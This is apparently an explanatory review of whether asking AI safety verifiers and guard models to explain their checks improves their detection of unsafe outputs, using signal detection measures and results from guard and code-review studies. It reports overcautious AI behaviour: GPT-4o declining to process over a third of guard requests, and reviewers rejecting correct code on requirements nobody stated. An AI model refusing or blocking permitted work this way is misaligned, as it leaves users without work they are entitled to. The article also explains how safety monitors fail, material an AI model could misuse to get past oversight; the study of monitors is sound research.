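# Whether asking AI verifiers to explain their checks improves detection of unsafe outputs

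## What a verifier is and what it means to ask for an explanation

An AI verifier is a language model that reads what another AI system has written or proposes to do and returns a verdict, either to block it or to let it through. Companies use verifiers to check chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or operating other software) because nobody can read every reply or command before it takes effect, and because training a system to behave safely does not always work. A guard is a verifier trained specifically to classify content. A general-purpose model can do the same job with only a written instruction.

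Verifiers are a form of LLM-as-a-judge, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines as using one language model to evaluate the outputs of another, typically against stated criteria. Most judges grade qualities such as relevance or correctness, whereas a verifier's judgment directly determines whether a reply reaches the user or a command runs.

Many verifiers return a single word, which can be hard to work with. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly labelled as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish the user was cooking. An operator who sees only the label can tell that the judge made a mistake but not why. Such judges often can output only a fixed set of verdicts, so the researchers had a separate language model propose considerations on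 each side. It listed cutting off heads and distressing imagery for "harmful", and a culinary context and a genuine inquiry for "harmless". These considerations give an operator some idea how to amend the criteria.

An explanation request instructs the verifier itself to state its reasons or what it checked, and it may add no more than a sentence to the prompt. Operators add it because they want a record that a person can audit later, and because they hope that having to give reasons will improve the verifier's verdicts. An explanation can provide that record without improving the verdicts.

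### From input to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard built by researchers at Meta. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team had labelled as safe or unsafe. Each time the guard runs, it receives a numbered list of forbidden categories with a description of each, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the format for the answer.

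In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot tells them to steal one from the zoo. The guard returns "safe" when told to assess the user's message, since there is nothing wrong with the question. When told to assess the chatbot's reply, it returns "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code O3, which stands for criminal planning. The software around the guard can then withhold the reply.

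A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Inan and colleagues chose a format in which "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens and come first, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a suspicion score. The operator sets a threshold, the score at which the guard blocks.

A guard can catch many unsafe prompts without writing any reasons. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a scoring guard, with a threshold of 0.50, that screened users' prompts before they reached a chatbot. The guard blocked 517 of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and 181 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest. With the guard in place, the chatbot answered 17 of these 720 prompts, down from 527. The guard also blocked 24 of XSTest's safe prompts. It screened prompts rather than outputs, but the mechanism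 is the same, and the figures suggest that on plainly harmful material, asking for explanations could improve little except the false alarms.

Some systems run more than one check on a reply. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, screens every reply for forbidden content before delivery, looks for harmful meaning that explicit rules miss, and generates several variants of the reply to see whether they agree. If the system has retrieved documents, a model also assesses whether those documents support the reply's claims.

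Reviewing an agent's action is a different task. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder called "old-backups". The verifier receives the request, the command and perhaps some facts about the server, and must return "approve" or "block" before the command runs. The advice to steal a tiger is objectionable on its face, but whether the deletion does any damage depends on facts that the command does not show, such as whether another copy of the backups exists.

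Some verifiers check actions with fixed rules instead of a language model. Given a command that uses grep, a standard program for searching text, the verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) checks whether grep is installed, whether the command's syntax is valid, and whether grep accepts each option, all without running the command. Each check is an operation that either ran or did not. The verifiers in *CIVeX* (2026) include language models, which receive a diagram of what causes what and a summary of past observations, then judge whether an agent should go ahead with an intervention. *CIVeX* tests a terse version, limited to 20 tokens and a one-word verdict, and a version that reasons first. It concludes that a language model enforces the safety limit only when its reasoning step is correct, whereas a fixed algorithm enforces it by construction.

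### Five set-ups

"Asking for an explanation" covers several arrangements, and results for one may not hold for another. The table shows five, applied to the chatbot's reply about the tiger, with wording invented for illustration.

| Set-up | Instruction | What the verifier writes |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Answer "safe" or "unsafe". | Unsafe. |
| Reasons, then verdict | Explain your reasoning, then answer. | The reply tells the user to steal an animal. Theft is a crime, and the policy forbids encouraging crime. Unsafe. |
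| Verdict, then reasons | Answer, then explain your answer. | Unsafe. The reply tells the user to steal an animal, and the policy forbids encouraging crime. |
| Statement of what was checked | List what you checked and give your answer. | Violence: none found. Sexual content: none found. Criminal planning: the reply recommends theft. Unsafe. |
| Built-in reasoning, on or off | Answer "safe" or "unsafe". | On: a passage of reasoning that the model produces unprompted, then "Unsafe". Off: "Unsafe" alone. |

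Llama Guard is a verdict-only guard, although the category code it gives after "unsafe" is a very small step towards giving reasons after the verdict. A reasoning guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict, whether it was instructed or trained to do so.

A verifier might explain that it blocked the deletion command because the user asked for more space, the folder holds backups, and nothing in the request mentions backups. A statement of what was checked instead reports an activity. If the verifier writes "confirmed that a second copy exists", that sentence is true only if something inspected the server. A language model without access to the server can produce the sentence anyway, having read only the text it was given. The rule-based verifier in *Look Before You Leap* could print an accurate list of its checks, since the program ran them.

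There is little direct evidence on this set-up. The closest comes from *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), where researchers gave models ordinary tasks to perform on harmful text. When the prompt explicitly asked for a safety check first, the rate of harmful responses fell in every model tested, and to below 0.05 in several, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Those models were about to do the task themselves, so the experiment does not test whether a verifier does better at reviewing output it did not produce.

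The fifth set-up arose from a change in how developers train models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of getting a model to reason in writing. A user can prompt for it by supplying worked examples or adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", or the developer can train the model to write out its reasoning automatically before the final answer, as OpenAI did with o1 and DeepSeek with R1. Some models with built-in reasoning let users switch it on or off. Built-in reasoning complicates comparisons because a researcher who tells such a model to answer in one word may record a verdict-only result when the model wrote several paragraphs first. If the model also has to explain its verdict afterwards, the reasoning before the verdict and the explanation after it may not agree.

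### Why the order matters

A language model writes from left to right. Each token depends on the text that is already there and on nothing that comes later. Let $x$ be the item under review, $r$ the instruction, $e$ the explanation and $v$ the verdict. If the verdict comes first, its probability is

$$P(v \mid x, r),$$

and $e$ does not appear in it. If the explanation comes first, the probability becomes

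$$P(v \mid x, r) = \sum_e P(e \mid x, r)\,P(v \mid x, r, e),$$

a weighted average over all the explanations that the model might have written. In any one run the model writes one of them, and the verdict then depends on the item and on that explanation together. So an explanation can change the verdict only if it stands before it.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared explaining a label after choosing it with explaining first. The task was to read two sentences and label the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The researchers collected explanations from human annotators and built two kinds of system. PredictAndExplain chose a label and then generated a justification for it. ExplainThenPredict generated an explanation, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone, without seeing the sentences. Putting the explanation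 first lowered accuracy from 83.96% to 81.59% in the simpler version of the system, while the share of correct explanations rose from 34.68% to 49.8%. The researchers graded those explanations by hand on only 100 test items, and they had tuned PredictAndExplain for accurate labels and ExplainThenPredict for fluent explanations, so some of the gap probably comes from the tuning. ExplainThenPredict's label had to come from the explanation, because the second network saw nothing else. A present-day verifier that reasons first can still read the item when it reaches its verdict, so the verdict may depend little on the reasons it gave.

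Explaining before answering returned in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out, and the largest models then solved far more school mathematics problems. When the examples gave the answer before the reasoning, performance was about the same as with no reasoning. Having the model print a row of dots before the answer did not help either, which suggests that the improvement came from the content of the steps.

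It is uncertain how far these gains carry over to verifiers. They were largest on complicated problems and very small or negative on the easiest ones, which took a single step. Recognising that a reply recommends theft seems to take about one step, while working out whether a deletion is safe seems to take many. Wei and colleagues also found no benefit in models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters, and Llama Guard has seven billion. That limit is out of date, since developers have trained much smaller models to reason, but it is still a reason not to assume that every small guard will improve when prompted to think.

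Language models became common as judges in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) argued that earlier judging templates had the model state its conclusion before explaining it, so the explanation could not support the conclusion. It proposed a template that asks for the evidence before the score.

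The argument about order is sound, but it covers only the text of the explanation. The request is part of the prompt, $r$ in the formulas above, and the prompt always precedes the verdict. A model that has read "you will have to justify your answer" may therefore return a different verdict even if the justification comes last. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) contains some evidence that this matters. It found that when ChatGPT rated texts, rating first and explaining afterwards was neither significantly better nor significantly worse than analysing first, and it advised always asking for an explanation in one order or the other. The study measured agreement with human ratings rather than detection of unsafe content, and failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. An experiment on verifiers should still include the verdict-then-reasons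 set-up, because comparing verdict only with reasons first cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of the reasoning.

An explanation that comes before the verdict does not necessarily influence it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) notes that temporal order does not establish causation, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that models often reason towards an answer they have already settled on. The order does reliably affect the score, however. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) observed that models which explain first tend to be more confident in their predictions, because the prediction is conditioned on an explanation that argues for it. If a guard's operator relies on a graded suspicion score, this could mean fewer scores in the middle of the range and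 less room to adjust the threshold.

An operator deciding whether to ask the verifier on the server for explanations needs to know whether the request changes how often the verifier blocks commands, and whether it improves discrimination, meaning how well the verifier distinguishes the harmful deletion from the routine one. The blocking rate alone is not enough, because a verifier that blocks everything stops every dangerous command but is useless. The command may also come with a note claiming that the operations team has already approved it. A request that improves the verifier's assessment of the command may or may not make it less likely to accept that claim.

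## Blocking more outputs is not the same as detecting more unsafe ones

Anyone testing a verifier needs outputs known to be unsafe and outputs known to be safe. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the verifier blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it blocks. If the verifier on the server blocks 8 of 10 harmful deletions and 5 of 100 routine ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 5%.

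Recall can rise because the verifier has improved its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell harmful deletions from routine ones, or because it has lowered its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more harmful deletions but also more routine ones. An operator can usually lower the threshold without asking for explanations, by changing the cut-off score or telling the verifier to be stricter.

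A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between distinguishing cases better and acting more often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 when their accuracy on cases that needed the tool was averaged with their accuracy on cases that did not. They distinguished the cases about equally well, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when it should not have.

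### Measuring discrimination with d′

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception, separates discrimination from the threshold. It assumes that every output produces some level of suspicion in the verifier. The levels for safe outputs form a bell curve around a low average, and those for unsafe outputs form a bell curve around a higher one. The curves overlap, so no threshold catches every unsafe output without blocking some safe ones. The distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

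$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$$

The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area below it, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. If recall equals the false-positive rate, d′ is 0 and the verdicts are no better than guessing. A randomly chosen unsafe output looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one 76% of the time when d′ is 1, and 98% of the time when d′ is 3.

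Subtracting the percentages would be misleading, because moving the threshold by a fixed amount changes a small percentage less than one near 50%. A rise from 5% to 17% is 12 points and a rise from 20% to 44% is 24, but both are about 0.69 on the z scale. The same lowering of the threshold could therefore produce both rises.

For scale, the guard in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* has a d′ of about 2.6, calculated from its XSTest results.

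The theory also has a measure of the threshold, called the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{recall}) + z(\text{false-positive rate})\right]$$

A lower c means the verifier blocks more readily. But c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages, so it also changes when the averages move apart. It therefore has to be interpreted together with d′.

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes cases where one kind of item varies more than the other. If unsafe outputs vary more than safe ones, a verifier that merely lowers its threshold will appear to discriminate less well. A verifier that returns a graded score avoids this problem because a tester can try every threshold and plot recall against the false-positive rate. The area under that curve measures discrimination without assuming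 a particular shape for the score distributions. A tester can also compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%.

### A rise from 20% to 44%

Only one study appears to have directly measured how asking a verifier to explain its checks affects its blocking of unsafe material. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) asked a scanning agent to state what it had checked. Its blocking rate rose from 20% to 44% when the prompt described the agent as the only control, and stayed flat when the prompt described it as one of several.

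All the material was unsafe, so both figures are recall rates and the experiment has no false-positive rate. Calculating d′ requires both rates, so the table uses invented false-positive rates to show how much d′ depends on them.

| Illustrative case | Recall | False-positive rate (invented) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation request | 20% | 5% | 0.80 |
| Request, false alarms unchanged | 44% | 5% | 1.49 |
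| Request, false alarms rise | 44% | 17% | 0.80 |

If false alarms stay at 5%, asking for an explanation has made the verifier a good deal better at telling unsafe outputs from safe ones. If they rise to 17%, the verifier tells them apart only as well as before and is just more cautious. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands a day, 10 of them harmful. Without the request for an explanation, the verifier stops 2 harmful commands and about 50 safe ones. With it, the verifier stops 4 or 5 harmful commands, along with about 50 safe ones if false alarms stay at 5% or about 168 if they rise to 17%.

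Even the rise in recall is uncertain. Sidot published the study through Senthex, a security vendor, and ran only one scenario, about 20 times in each condition. The results show how a verifier reacts to that scenario but provide little evidence about unsafe outputs in general. The comparison was also a side check on whether questioning the agent would disturb the study's other measurements, not a test of explanations as a safeguard.

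Sidot does not give the counts behind the two percentages. Since 44% of 20 runs is not a whole number, at least one condition probably had a different number of usable runs. Counts of 4 in 20 and 8 in 18 would fit. On those counts, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that unlikely about one time in six. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 8% to 42% without the request and 25% to 66% with it.

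It is also unclear whether 20% is the right baseline. The study used two versions of the material under review. In a larger count on one version, without asking for explanations, Sidot found that the agent described as the only control blocked 24 of 59 runs, or 41%. Compared with that, 44% is barely an increase. On the other version, the agent blocked about 20% of 40 runs, averaged over both descriptions of its role. Because this matches the starting figure, the explanation runs may have used the second version, which would make the comparison fair, but Sidot does not say which version they used.

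So the result is a reason to run a proper experiment, and too weak to support a claim that explanation requests double detection.

### Code reviewers asked to explain

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, ran a larger experiment on a related task. They gave five models a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each task had a correct program as well as a buggy one. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", and another asked for the same verdict followed by a brief explanation.

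Here, blocking a program means rejecting it. Recall is the share of buggy programs the model rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct programs it rejects. Jin and Chen instead use "false positive" for buggy code that the model accepts. The table gives their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, along with d′ values calculated from those results.

| Model | Recall, verdict only → with explanation | False-positive rate | d′ |
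|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 58.5% | 2.55 → 2.53 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.6% → 98.8% | 26.2% → 34.1% | 2.55 → 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% → 92.7% | 25.6% → 23.2% | 2.00 → 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% → 93.3% | 57.3% → 86.6% | 0.76 → 0.38 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.9% → 31.1% | 1.83 → 1.53 |

GPT-4o went from missing 4 buggy programs to missing none, and from rejecting 43 correct programs to rejecting 96. Its d′ hardly changed, so almost all the extra blocking seems to come from a lower threshold for rejecting programs. Llama 3.1 also rejected more programs of both kinds, while Mistral Small did the opposite, letting more buggy code through. With 164 programs of each kind, every d′ in the table has a standard error of at least 0.15. By a rough calculation, none of the five changes in d′ is clearly larger than chance would produce.

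When recall is 100%, d′ is hard to estimate because z(100%) is infinite. The table uses the usual correction throughout, which adds half a case to the number of blocks and one case to the total. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, GPT-4o's rejections of correct code rose from 35.9% to 74.1% with explanations, and its acceptance of buggy code fell from 3.7% to zero. The same calculation gives a d′ of 2.14 without explanations and 2.45 with them. The second figure depends heavily on the correction, so the increase in d′ is uncertain, but GPT-4o clearly rejected about twice as many correct programs.

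GPT-4o gave its verdict before its explanation in this experiment, so it must have responded to the request for an explanation rather than the explanation itself. Jin and Chen also tested a longer prompt that asked GPT-4o to repair any code it rejected, and with that prompt it rejected 73.2% of the correct HumanEval programs.

Code review is only a stand-in for safety review, because a bug is a failure to meet a stated requirement and the programs were small and self-contained. But this is the closest available comparison that includes both faulty and sound items. Its GPT-4o results support the pessimistic row of the illustrative table more than the optimistic one.

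Research on safety instructions has found a similar pattern. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, while keeping users' requests the same. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a correct detection and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Across 13 models, c fell from 0.506 under vague instructions to 0.435 under explicit ones and 0.363 under explicit ones with a default for doubtful cases. The corresponding d′ values, 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, did not differ significantly.

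A model with exactly those average values would refuse about 75% of unsafe requests under the vague instructions and about 80% under the most detailed ones, while its refusals of safe requests would rise from 4.6% to 5.8%. A developer who looked only at the unsafe requests would see a modest improvement in safety and might conclude that the clearer instructions had made the model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

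Some prompts affected d′, which averaged 2.46 when models were told to answer directly where possible and 2.25 when they were told to answer only when evidence supported the answer. But the effect on c was much larger and more consistent, and all 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. These models were deciding whether to help a user, and none was asked to explain a verdict on another system's output. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, but the pattern held for the ten open-weight models alone, on 850 requests.

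### Why a request might increase blocking

Asking a verifier to explain its checks could make it block more outputs by giving it more computation before its verdict, by drawing its attention to whatever makes the output unsafe, or by signalling that somebody suspects a problem. More than one of these could happen at once.

Every token that a model processes before its verdict gives it more computation to work on the problem, even if the token means nothing. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots did not help, but some newer models do benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers put filler, such as dots or counting, between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

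The benefit is not general. *Think Fast* (2026) tested between 10 and 1,000 filler tokens and found practically no effect in results pooled across many benchmarks. There is also no evidence here that filler helps a model recognise unsafe outputs. The explanations in Jin and Chen's experiment came after the verdict, so they cannot have helped in this way.

Asking for an explanation may draw a verifier's attention to the unsafe feature of an output. For example, a verifier that has to describe the deletion command may write that the folder holds the only known backups, and then base its verdict on text that includes this fact. Without the request, it might have given the folder's name little weight among everything else in the prompt. If this is what happens, recall should rise without a matching rise in false alarms. However, a verifier that concentrates on alarming details may also block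 safe outputs that only look dangerous, such as the question about cutting the heads off fish.

Asking a verifier to explain its check may signal that something is wrong. People seldom ask for a justification when they expect no problem, and a model trained on human writing may have learned that association. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their prompts could have signalled stricter criteria. Consistent with this, 14.1% of the reasons their models gave for rejecting correct code relied on a requirement that nobody had stated. Outside safety, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that asking for an explanation changed the choices some models made between risky options, while more than half of the models with built-in reasoning remained stable.

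Sidot's result fits this last cause somewhat better than it fits extra computation. The agent had to state its checks under both descriptions of its role, so it could presumably do a similar amount of computation under each, yet it blocked more often under only one. However, with about 20 runs per condition, the blocking rate could look flat despite a real change of 20 points or more.

### Controls that would separate the causes

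Each cause would produce a different pattern of results in an experiment that includes safe outputs, a neutral writing task and several wordings of the request. The table shows the pattern for each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Blocking of safe outputs | Neutral writing of equal length | Changes in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Does not rise | Raises recall as much as explaining does | Matter little |
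| Attention to the unsafe feature | Rises little, except for safe outputs that look dangerous | Raises recall less than explaining does | Matter if they direct attention elsewhere |
| Signal of suspicion | Rises with recall | Has little effect | Move blocking up or down |

The safe outputs should resemble the unsafe ones. If every harmful command deletes something and every safe command lists files, a verifier can score well by blocking all deletions. Dong and colleagues built their questions so that the same tool was right in one situation and wrong in another. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. For the verifier on the server, the same deletion command could appear once with a confirmed second copy of the backups and once without. A verifier that blocks both versions is responding to the word "backups" rather than to whether a second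 copy exists.

For the neutral task, the verifier could write something unrelated to safety before its verdict, at the same length as its explanations. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) used this kind of control in experiments where one agent tried to persuade another. The persuasion rate was 65.8% with real reasoning and 62.3% with meaningless padding of exactly the same length, so much of the argument's apparent persuasiveness came from its length. Repeating a conclusion to the same length produced a higher rate than either, at 70.9%.

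Explanations should be compared with more than one kind of neutral text, because filler can itself lower accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication problems. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Fibonacci numbers raised the accuracy of one Qwen3 model by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut it to almost nothing, largely because the model abandoned the required answer format. A tester who used only lists of animals would conclude that explaining was far better than neutral writing. A plain description of the output is another useful comparison, because it makes the verifier attend to the content without asking whether anything is wrong.

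The wording of a prompt can reverse the apparent effect of asking for written analysis. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict and 22.0% when it also had to explain. Acceptance rose to 72.0% when the prompt told it to list what the requirement demanded, mark each item as satisfied or not, and then decide. It rose to 85.4% when the prompt told it to describe what the program should do and what it actually did, and then compare them. On MBPP, however, the checklist prompt lowered GPT-4o's acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study used only correct programs, so it can't show whether the alternative prompts helped GPT-4o tell correct programs from incorrect ones or only made it more lenient.

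An experiment on verifiers should therefore word the request for an explanation in several ways. "Explain any problems you find" suggests that there are problems, whereas "give the reasons for and against approval" does not. The experiment should also ask sometimes whether the output is safe and sometimes whether it is unsafe. When Dong and colleagues reversed their questions for 16 models, they found that four had seemed cautious mostly because they tended to answer "no", whatever it meant. A verifier with that tendency would block too many outputs when asked "Is this safe?" and too few when asked "Is this unsafe?"

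Such an experiment doesn't need to be large. A tester needs about 60 unsafe outputs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 20% to 44% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing a false-positive rate of 5% from one of 17% takes a little over 100 safe outputs in each condition. The outputs should come from different scenarios, because running one scenario 60 times would show only how the verifier handles that scenario.

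## Accuracy with and without reasoning before the verdict

An operator can ask a general-purpose model to explain itself, but since early 2025 developers have also trained guards to write out their reasoning on every check. Tests of these guards are much larger than the experiments on explanation requests and include both safe and unsafe items. Several developers report large gains in accuracy, but Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small model with and without reasoning and found the two versions equally accurate.

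### How developers train a reasoning guard

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard that later studies often use for comparison. It reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply and gives three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. It comes in versions with one, three and eight billion parameters.

The researchers first needed reasoning for the guard to learn from. They took four public datasets of labeled prompts and replies, gave GPT-4o each item with its correct labels, and told it to write the steps leading to those labels. For the reply about stealing a tiger, GPT-4o would have seen the label "harmful" and written a few short steps explaining why. The process produced about 127,500 examples with 460,000 steps, an average of between three and four per example.

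Next came supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples. With $x$ for the item under review, $r$ for the instruction, $e$ for the explanation and $v$ for the verdict, as before, the training minimises

$$-\log P(e, v \mid x, r) = -\log P(e \mid x, r) - \log P(v \mid x, r, e).$$

The first term on the right covers the reasoning, and the second covers the verdict that follows. The reasoning is much longer than the verdict. The finished eight-billion-parameter guard writes about 260 tokens per check, compared with 17 for a verdict-only version, so the model mostly learns to write explanations in this stage.

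The last stage was preference training on hard cases. Liu and colleagues ran the guard several times on each training example, with some randomness, and kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They added hard cases found by guards trained on parts of the data. From each example they took one output with the right verdict, $y^+$, and one with the wrong verdict, $y^-$, and minimised

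$$-\alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y^-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

$P$ is the probability that the guard gives to an output, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the guard's probabilities may move from their values before this stage. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and is higher for examples that the guard got wrong more often. The loss falls as the right output gains probability relative to the wrong one. Only the verdict determines which output counts as right, so this stage also rewards a poor argument that reaches the correct verdict.

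### F1 and the early results

Studies of guards usually report accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of blocked items that really are unsafe:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and most papers multiply it by 100. Suppose again that the verifier on the server blocks 8 of 10 harmful deletions and 5 of 100 routine ones. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 62% because 8 of the 13 deletions it blocks are harmful, and its F1 is 70.

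F1 depends on the mix of items as well as on the verifier. If there were 1,000 routine deletions and the verifier still blocked 5% of them, its precision would fall to 14% and its F1 to 24, although it would distinguish the two kinds as well as before. F1 scores are therefore comparable only on the same test set. F1 also changes with the threshold, so a higher F1, unlike a higher d′, doesn't prove better discrimination.

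Liu and colleagues tested GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks and averaged its F1 over the three kinds of verdict. The largest version scored 84.1, while Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's verdict-only guard, scored 63.3. GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning that GuardReasoner learned from, scored 78.6 when prompted to reason step by step.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern a month later in *ThinkGuard*. They trained Llama Guard 3 further on labelled conversations, each with a critique by a larger model explaining the label. The resulting guard averaged 74.8 on four benchmarks, against 64.4 for the original Llama Guard 3. But ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its critique, so it is not a reasoning guard in the sense used here.

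These early leads were smaller over stronger models. On Liu and colleagues' tests, WildGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard that gives only a verdict, averaged 82.0, slightly above the smallest GuardReasoner and two points below the largest.

### Why comparing different guards is not enough

GuardReasoner's largest version and Llama Guard 3 both began as Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, but different teams trained them on different data. A 21-point gap between them could come from the reasoning, the data or the training method.

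Training data alone can make a large difference to accuracy, even with no change in whether a guard reasons. *ReasoningShield* (2025) compares two guards built on the same one-billion-parameter base, both given supervised and then preference-based training. On a test of whether other models' written reasoning was safe, the guard trained on that kind of text averaged 87.5, nearly nine points above GuardReasoner's 78.7.

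Results also depend on how answers are scored. Llama Guard 3 gets 53.1 on the ToxicChat benchmark in Liu and colleagues' results and 43.4 in Wen and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues required most guards to name the right category of harm as well as recognise that an item was unsafe.

A better control, which both teams included, is a copy of the same model trained on the same items with the reasoning removed. Wen and colleagues' copy averaged 72.3, so the critiques could account for 2.5 points of ThinkGuard's ten-point lead. Liu and colleagues' one-billion-parameter copy averaged 74.7, compared with 81.0 for the version trained on reasoning. Preference training then added only about one more point.

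The score of Liu and colleagues' control, however, fell as the model grew, from 74.7 at one billion parameters to 67.5 at eight billion. At eight billion, training on one of the four datasets gave an F1 of 87.7 for recognising refusals, but training on all four lowered it to 56.6. More data and a bigger model should not normally lower scores, so the training of the control may have gone wrong, in which case the comparison would exaggerate what reasoning adds.

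Prompting the same general-purpose model with and without a request to reason avoids the problem of training, and it is closer to what an operator does when asking for explanations. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average from 73.7 to 78.6 on Liu and colleagues' tests, and from 64.4 to 71.2 on Wen and colleagues'. The older GPT-4 barely changed on Liu and colleagues' tests, going from 79.6 to 79.9.

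The rise in GPT-4o's F1 is some of the better evidence that asking for reasons can help, but its cause is uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to process 36.8% of their requests on average, apparently because the items contained harmful text. They counted each non-answer as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". A prompt that led GPT-4o to answer more often could therefore have raised its F1 without making it judge any item more carefully.

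### Removing only the reasoning

Na designed a test to isolate the effect of the reasoning. Na used the public version of GuardReasoner's training data, which by Na's count contains 127,465 examples, each with reasoning and the correct verdicts. Na trained one copy of a model to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, and another to write only the verdicts. Both had the same data, training schedule and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model). Na trained each version three times from different random starting points and tested it on GuardReasoner's 13 benchmarks.

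The table gives the average F1. Llama and T5 both generate text. ModernBERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and outputs a score for each label, so it cannot write reasoning. Na calls the trained encoder LeanGuard.

| Model | Parameters | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
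| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | Not possible | 82.90 |

Reasoning made no measurable difference for Llama. Na reports that scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.4. With three runs of each version, the results are consistent with a true difference of about one point in either direction, but not with the six points that Liu and colleagues found at the same model size.

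Na scored the released one-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which reasons before its verdict, at 82.05, close to the 81.75 or 81.98 in Liu and colleagues' own tables. The two papers differ by almost seven points on the same model's score without reasoning. The most plausible explanation is that Liu and colleagues' control was weak, since Na's verdict-only model did well after a single pass through the data.

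T5 lost seven points when it had to reason before giving a verdict. Na suspects the cause is exposure bias. The model is trained only to continue correct text, but during a check it must continue its own, and one early mistake can lead to errors in everything after it. A very small model that writes poor reasoning would suffer from this most, so the T5 result is weak evidence about larger guards.

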